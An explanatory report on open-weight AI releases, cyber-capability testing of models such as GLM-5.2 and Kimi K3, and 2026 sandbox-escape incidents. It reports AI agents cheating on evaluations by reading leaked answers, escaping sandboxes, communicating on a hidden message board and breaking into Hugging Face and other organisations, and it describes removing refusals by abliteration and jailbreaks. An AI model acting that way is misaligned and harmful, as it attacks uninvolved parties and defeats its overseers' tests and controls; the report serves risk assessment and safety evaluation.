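# Open-weight AI models: sandboxed testing, irreversible release and thresholds for cyber capability

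## What is an open-weight release, and what can a sandbox contain?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question or a block of program code, into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's permission and can also alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

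The skill that helps a model find and repair faults in software also helps it attack software. Developers and government institutes test models for this skill, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the program under test from affecting anything outside it. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can run copies of the model wherever they choose, and nobody can recall those copies.

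### Weights, source code and licences

A set of weights is a large but otherwise ordinary file. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a note on Willison's software blog (Willison, 2026). A copy fits on one hard drive, though running a model of that size takes many specialised processors. Most of the expense is in development, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with contributions from over a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the weights pays only for the computing time to run the model.

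Developers give outsiders different degrees of access to their models. Bengio and colleagues' list starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, followed by models available through an app, through an API, or through an API that also allows further training. Next are models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, and last are models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. After that point, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model or shut it down.

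"Open source" is a stricter term, usually implying that developers also publish what others need to study and rebuild the model, under a licence with few conditions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) analysed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. There are exceptions outside that sample, such as the national model from a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights, data and training code.

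Press coverage often blurs the terms "open-weight" and "open-source", as it did with Kimi K3. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Kimi as an example of a model that is both open-weight and open-source. Willison's account is better because it quotes the licence itself. Companies that sell access to models and take in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months need a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison also notes that Moonshot's own materials use the term "open weight". The label matters less for misuse than it might seem, because a licence restrains firms that care about being sued but not someone who already intends to break the law, and such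 a person needs the weights, not the training data.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A company that runs a closed model can monitor requests, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers (separate programs that look for signs of misuse), ban users and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. CBS News describes a recent case in which Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it runs the system those people were using.

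Refusal training, by contrast, teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse is part of the file that people download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access to the model, and that anyone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In AISI's own tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal without changing the weights.

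One common method of removing a model's refusals is called "abliteration". Peter Garraghan of Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He may be exaggerating slightly, since his company sells protection for AI systems, but Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term, so finding one takes no expertise.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter the use of its own copy. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison counted seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Any of them could screen its customers' requests, but a customer who disliked the screening could switch to another provider or download the weights.

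### Why a developer cannot take a release back

AISI writes that after an open-weight release, the developer's options for detecting misuse, repairing safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model "are lost permanently". Other people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. For models with dangerous capabilities, release therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The limit to dangerous capabilities is important because permanent access to a model that can do little damage is no great worry. Irreversibility is therefore not in itself a reason against release, but it makes mistakes about what the model can do more serious.

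Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering what a developer might try after release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts a significant barrier in the way of casual users, but a determined person will look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but users who prefer the faulty one can keep it. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, can install a fix for all its users at once.

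Permanence is also one reason people use open-weight models. AISI lists as a benefit that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire, and its own researchers rely on access to weights for some of their safety work. If a developer could disable every downloaded copy, users would have less reason to download the model.

Keeping a model closed preserves control only as long as nobody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. A thief would get much the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though the stolen model would probably be more capable.

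### What a test consists of

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it is willing to do. If a model refuses to write an attack program, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have written one. So UK AISI / CAISI (2026) switched off the system-level safeguards of US closed models before comparing them with Kimi K3. The tests were run jointly by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

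Some evaluations set short exercises, such as finding the flaw in a given piece of software. Others use an AI agent, which is a model that acts through software tools. The agent issues a command, reads the output and uses it to choose the next command, and can continue for hours. AISI runs agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack.

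An agent in such a test must be free to attack something, so testers confine it to a sandbox. Bengio and colleagues define sandboxing as restricting an AI system's ability to affect the external world directly, for instance by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. Blocking every command would be safe, but the test would then measure nothing, so on a cyber range the agent's commands should reach the simulated machines and nothing else.

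The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. On its short exercises, AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. It did no tuning specific to the open-weight models, and says its results therefore probably understate their maximum ability slightly. Someone who puts in more effort than the testers did may get better performance from the same model.

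One way to add more is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, or a language community might adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect. The same process can undo refusal training. In a separate post on managing the risks of open-weight models, AISI describes removing safeguards as quick and cheap. The evidence is more mixed on whether fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills that a model lacked.

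### Two meanings of containment

People who discuss these tests use "containment" to mean either keeping the tester's own running copy of a model inside the sandbox (containment of the test) or keeping control of who holds and runs the weights (containment of the model). CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight policy, uses the second, wider meaning when it concludes that released models "cannot be contained".

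A developer can succeed at one and fail completely at the other. Suppose a developer tests a model in a flawless sandbox, finds that it can break into company networks, and publishes the weights anyway. The test harmed nobody, but everyone who downloads the model can now run it outside the sandbox, on a machine connected to the internet. Conversely, an agent built on a closed model can break out of its test and reach real computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face's servers. That is a serious failure of the sandbox, but a developer that still has sole possession of the weights can stop the run and decide who uses the model next.

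The two kinds of containment overlap if an intruder or the agent copies the weights off the test machine. A sandbox that guards against this protects both kinds before the weights are published, but afterwards it protects only the people and systems near that test.

### Who can test, and what the result can still change

Before anyone else has access to the weights, the developer can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and try whatever a hostile user might try later. If the results are bad, it can still retrain the model, delay it, offer it only as a hosted service, or never release it. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, adopted a policy under which approval for the website or the API does not carry over to the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), which describes the policy, also reports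 that DeepSeek plans to test candidates for download with the protections of its hosted service turned off. This makes sense because a copy that runs elsewhere may not have those protections. The drawback of testing at this stage is that the developer judges its own product, unless it lets outsiders test the model too.

Outside testers may be able to assess a model before its weights are released, while it is only a hosted service. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by the 27th. UK AISI / CAISI published a preliminary assessment on the 23rd. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the testers to a selection of tests, and they estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for the other models. Testers in this position work through the developer's interface and can fine-tune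 the model only if the developer offers that. Moonshot could still have responded to a worrying result by postponing the release or by giving the weights to a smaller group first, which is known as staged release. It had four days between the assessment and its deadline, and it published the weights on schedule.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can test it, including people who will keep their findings to themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. By then, the findings could not change who had the model. They could still help defenders decide which attacks to prepare for, help companies decide whether to host the model, and influence what Z.ai or its competitors publish next.

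Outsiders therefore tend to get full access to a model only when their findings can no longer affect its release. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can avoid this by giving auditors full access before publication. However, Zhang cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Mila institute, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A developer that discovers it has missed something can tighten access to a closed model the same day, but it cannot do this once the weights are published. The decision to release therefore depends heavily on whether testers can examine a cyber-capable model without the test itself doing harm, whether the test shows what the model will be able to do after other people have modified it, and what result should be enough to stop the release.

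## What have tests found about the cyber abilities of open-weight models?

By late 2026, the strongest open-weight models could find flaws in software, turn some into working attacks and, in a minority of attempts, carry an attack through an entire simulated company network. They trailed the best closed models by about four to seven months on most measures. Much of the evidence comes from AISI and CAISI, and private testing firms have added results for the newest models.

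### Short tasks graded by human skill

AISI's "narrow" tasks are self-contained exercises. The testers set up a target with a weakness, and an agent passes if it exploits the weakness before using up its token budget. The tasks include finding flaws in a program, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking a website and breaking weak cryptography.

AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 are within reach of a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. In 2023, models succeeded on under 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they succeeded on about 50%, and a model had completed an expert-level task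 for the first time, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the British science ministry.

The same tasks can also be used to measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it completes would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models.

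Soon afterwards, the suite became too easy for the strongest closed models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six tasks lasting eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use these tasks to find the limit of that model's ability. This has been less of a problem for open-weight models, whose scores have resembled those of closed models from several months earlier.

### How a cyber range works

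A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills in a long attack. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulation of a corporate network, the agent starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) to reach the final target. AISI records how far the agent gets within 100 million tokens, and repeats the test ten times because the same model's results can vary widely between runs.

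The average step is a rough measure. An agent that gets stuck at step 12 gets no credit for later steps, even if it could complete each of them separately, and reaching step 16 may not mean that half the work is done. AISI also notes that when a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The distinction matters when using the score to judge the risk of misuse, because a human attacker using the model as an assistant could supply the plan.

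### The gap AISI measured in July 2026

AISI's July study covered GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, each of which may have been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released. For each, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Their results were also similar at each of the four skill levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

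Both open-weight models did worse on the range. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It used both kinds of test to estimate a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

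The best closed models could have pulled further ahead of open-weight models in ability even as the time lag between them shrank. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. The open-weight GLM-5.2 appeared two months later but matched models from before the jump. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

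CAISI reached a similar estimate by a different route. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, then combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

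1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the models' successes and failures. On its published scale, 400 more points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). Because the two institutes used mostly different tasks, their agreement on GLM-5.2 is better evidence than either result alone.

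The lag also depends on which abilities the testers include. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall, a figure that covers more than cyber skills. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the same model was five months behind.

### What an attempt costs

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, according to AISI. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but did not run the open-weight models on the developers' own services,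 so real costs may differ.

One range run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with V4-Pro. Those extra runs can make up for V4-Pro's low reliability on tasks it solves occasionally, but they don't help if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Kimi K3

Three weeks after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model was publicly available. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 while the model was still only a hosted service. They used The Last Ones and Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench benchmark.

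ExploitBench consists of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. As CAISI explains, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the vulnerability itself. It then has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. Sixteen markers record its progress. Early ones include making the program crash, and later ones involve reading and changing memory that should be off limits. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the share of available markers the model reaches, so a model can score fairly well without completing an attack.

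The following results for Kimi K3 come from UK AISI, CAISI and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

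GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, so two runs of the same benchmark can differ by three points. That variation is far too small to explain the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the US models.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones. Four closed models available to the public had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

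The Decoder suggests that the uneven results may be due to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have seen few examples of them. This would explain why Kimi K3 did better on general benchmarks than on exploits, but so would a lack of cyber training at Moonshot, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

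AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 the same way as GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro once its weights were public. The joint assessment, which the institutes updated on 12 August, is still labelled "preliminary".

### What zero in 41 and one in ten can show

A small sample can be consistent with quite different true abilities. Suppose that Kimi K3 has the same probability p of achieving arbitrary code execution on every task like those in ExploitBench, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of no successes in 41 attempts is then (1 − p)^41, which is about 5% when p = 7%. A result of no successes therefore rules out success rates above about 7%, using the conventional one-sided 95% bound, but does not rule out any lower rate.

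A rate of 7% is still far below the 49% that the leading US models achieved, so Kimi K3 is clearly weaker. It is less certain that Kimi K3 cannot produce a complete exploit at all. If attempts are independent and each has a 7% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Assuming independence may overstate the model's chances, however, because all 41 vulnerabilities are in V8. If Kimi K3 lacks some skill that every complete V8 exploit requires, no number of attempts will be enough.

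On the range, the model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 10%. If that is the true rate, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. So about 35% of the time, the institutes would have seen the same model fail all ten runs and had no complete attack to report.

The true success rate could also be well above one in ten, since a standard 95% interval for one success in ten attempts is 0.3% to about 45%. GPT-5.5 completed the same range in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's earlier testing, but ten runs each are too few to show which model is more reliable. The average step, 17 for Kimi K3, gives a steadier comparison because it uses information from every run. For a decision about releasing weights, though, the rare complete run is more worrying, because an attacker can repeat the attempt and needs only one success.

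### How often the models refused

SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays the finding from TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI estimates that GLM-5.2's abilities are only a few months behind those of the leading closed models, which agrees with the government tests.

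CAISI's results show that GLM-5.2 has some refusal training. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI sent it, and it usually still refused when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, even though each could run to 300 turns. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. Writing an exploit for a browser flaw is ordinary work for a security researcher, and the task gives no indication of what the user will do with the result. A malicious user can describe the work in the same neutral way.

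Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking.

A model that never refuses is easier to test, because a low score is then a sign of low ability rather than of refusals. The lack of refusals also means that the developer's safeguards gave little protection in these tasks, even before anyone modified the model.

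### GLM-5.3 and the months that followed

In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models had made in April. A partial answer came within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training that follows the main phase. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and writes that it grew faster than the company expected. The ability may be less accidental than this suggests, because Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

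On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's result, according to Z.ai's figures as the news site news.baeke.info (2026) relays them. The leading closed models scored 78.0% and 76.5% in the same comparison. These are a developer's scores for its own product, but two outside findings point the same way:

- Anthropic tested how often GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks on software vulnerabilities. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports. A difference of six is well within what chance could produce.
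- NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Mythos Preview, released in April, four months before GLM-5.3, scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing. The evidence therefore fairly consistently suggests that an open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level in exploit development by August. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open-weight competitors are dangerous, but its figure matches the one from Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in appearing both safe and capable. Realtid reports that GLM-5.3 refused Anthropic's openly harmful requests but complied in 64% of cases when the request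 came with a misleading cover story.

Longer attacks remained harder for open-weight models. Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model, run with its officially released weights, completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Kimi K3 had been the first open-weight model to complete any scenario, in August. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed twelve of twelve, according to Realtid, though the sets of scenarios differed.

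Irregular also found a problem with how some tests measure ability. In a separate exercise, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparison, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Cutting off internet access does not remove the memory, and the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it. This is a reason to be cautious about Z.ai's most flattering result, a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which beat the leading US models. CyberGym tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, and some of these may have been in a model's training data.

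Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks and tested how many attack goals models could achieve. A DeepSeek model with public weights achieved 73%, against 81% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers could use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, drawing on a report in WIRED, reports that DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's 27 on the harder network, where the attack had to pass from one company into another. A run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI. Two networks are a small sample, and partial goals are easier than a complete attack, so the narrow difference in scores should not outweigh Irregular's results. The comparison does suggest that the price advantage AISI found in July persisted.

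### What the tests leave out

Real companies have people and software looking for intruders. The Last Ones has neither, and it does not penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also deliberately included a route to the target. UK AISI / CAISI list all of these as differences from real networks. These differences make the calculation about repeated attempts too favourable to the attacker, since nine noisy failures on a real network might well alert someone before the tenth attempt.

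AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, without some of these simplifications. It has automated protection on its machines, stronger access controls and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, no human or AI team was responding to the attacks, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

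Some evidence suggests that active defence would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model average scores of 100% on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score. No comparable result exists for an open-weight model on Zero Energy. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI plans to test other companies' models. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model that could solve the range would appear during 2027, but this forecast is weak because the lag was measured on easier tests.

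Incomplete elicitation, by contrast, makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks, which keeps results comparable over time, but it acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software lower the scores. Even with 100 million tokens on a cyber range, it expects a larger budget to improve performance, especially for recent models. The ranking of models is more reliable than their absolute scores. AISI's comparisons for the two open-weight models in July stayed the same when it used 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks.

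Most tests also examine one model at a time, but someone who downloads weights can use several models together. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker on its own than GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but it approached the problems differently, and the two together could do more than either alone. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. The published scores therefore describe the models roughly as their developers released them.

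## Have sandboxes held when cyber-capable models were tested?

Test scores describe a model's ability only if its agents achieved them inside the sandbox. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, AISI and the start-up Frontier Security disclosed tests in which agents had reached the public internet. In most of these cases, the agents then attacked people or companies unconnected to the test. The one case involving an open-weight model was the mildest, and press accounts of it conflict.

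### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

Frontier Security, a US company launched in June 2026, tested Kimi K3 on defensive cybersecurity tasks and published its findings on 6 August. The tasks came from a public "capture the flag" benchmark, in which the solver proves success by producing a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's official files, including the solutions, were on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

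Frontier's sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub. Kimi K3 found that it could reach the site, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solution. Frontier's report said that "the model didn't solve the task natively at all" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The model attacked nobody, and Frontier said it had not used any previously unknown software flaw, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

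### Whose sandbox it was

Early reports gave the impression that the model had escaped from a British government facility. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, which carried an early Bloomberg story, described a sandbox "from the British government's AI Security Institute". The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say* described an environment "developed by" the institute, and *While American AI Models Race to Commit Felonies, China’s Kimi Broke Out* (2026), a reposted Gizmodo article, placed the loophole in the institute's testing framework. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an international incident log, also calls the sandbox British in its title, though it correctly notes that no harm occurred.

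According to a later version of the Bloomberg story, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier ran the test without AISI's involvement, using software that AISI gives away. Anyone can use this software, called Inspect, to build a test, and whoever builds the test chooses its settings, including which websites an agent may visit.

*Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?*, an article in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, traces the error to one of those settings. Frontier built its sandbox from an AISI template whose sample list of permitted websites includes GitHub. Alongside the list, AISI recommends against allowing internet access because agents commonly use it to get around other restrictions. On 8 August, Frontier issued a correction acknowledging that it had left GitHub on the list.

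AISI told WIRED that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible", as Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. It told Bloomberg that the tool had no inherent vulnerability and that Frontier's configuration caused the problem. AISI has an interest in defending its software, but Frontier conceded the main point in its correction. The sandbox belonged to Frontier, which was mostly at fault. AISI's template may also be slightly to blame, since users can easily copy a sample list without thinking about each entry. That would fit Frontier's statement that it never meant to allow internet access.

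### Did Kimi K3 lack restraint?

Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, accepted that the sandbox had a leak but told WIRED that Kimi K3 had taken advantage of it, "suggesting that it doesn't have [the same] internal guardrails". On this view, a better-trained model would have noticed the open connection and not used it. Frontier also argued that the incident was potentially more harmful than OpenAI's because attackers can download Kimi K3.

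AISI's research suggests that this behaviour is not peculiar to Kimi K3. On 21 July, AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that helps achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Both are closed models from developers that put considerable effort into safeguards. Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kimi K3 lacked guardrails its competitors have.

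Kimi K3 attacked nobody, but it would be equally wrong to credit it with restraint. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available online, so the model had no need to break into anything to get them.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "guardrails" to mean both refusing harmful requests and keeping within the limits of an accepted task. UK AISI / CAISI had already found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work, which is evidence about refusal. Reading the answers on GitHub is evidence about keeping within limits, and it mainly affects whoever is running the agent. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) argues that a model which grabs the answers as soon as it can is doing exactly what a malicious user would want. But a malicious user wants a model that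 follows orders and can get into protected systems, and visiting a site on the permitted list demonstrates neither. The incident is also poor evidence for Singer's remark to Bloomberg that Kimi K3 is "a very good hacking model", whether or not the remark is true.

The leak also released nothing new, since the weights were already public. What Frontier lost was a valid test result.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

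In the most serious incident, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, they ran on a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released. At that point it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

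OpenAI did not notice the attack until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to AI Under Heaven. The agents had exploited a vulnerability in OpenAI's systems, so this failure differed from one caused by an open entry on a settings page. OpenAI employees later told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had set up a message board on the company's network and that their exchanges there led to the attack, Engadget reports.

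METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The sharing had compromised the test even before any agent reached Hugging Face, because the results of 1,200 separate attempts mean little if the agents can share their work.

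Accounts differ on why the agents broke into another company. Engadget writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt counts as a success. METR's account is the better one because METR had examined the agents' reasoning.

The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model for escaping from a separate sandbox. KQED reports that this sandbox could reach the open internet only through a single internal service. Insurance Journal also lists reports that OpenAI found evidence of further escapes when it widened its investigation.

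### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked an outside firm.

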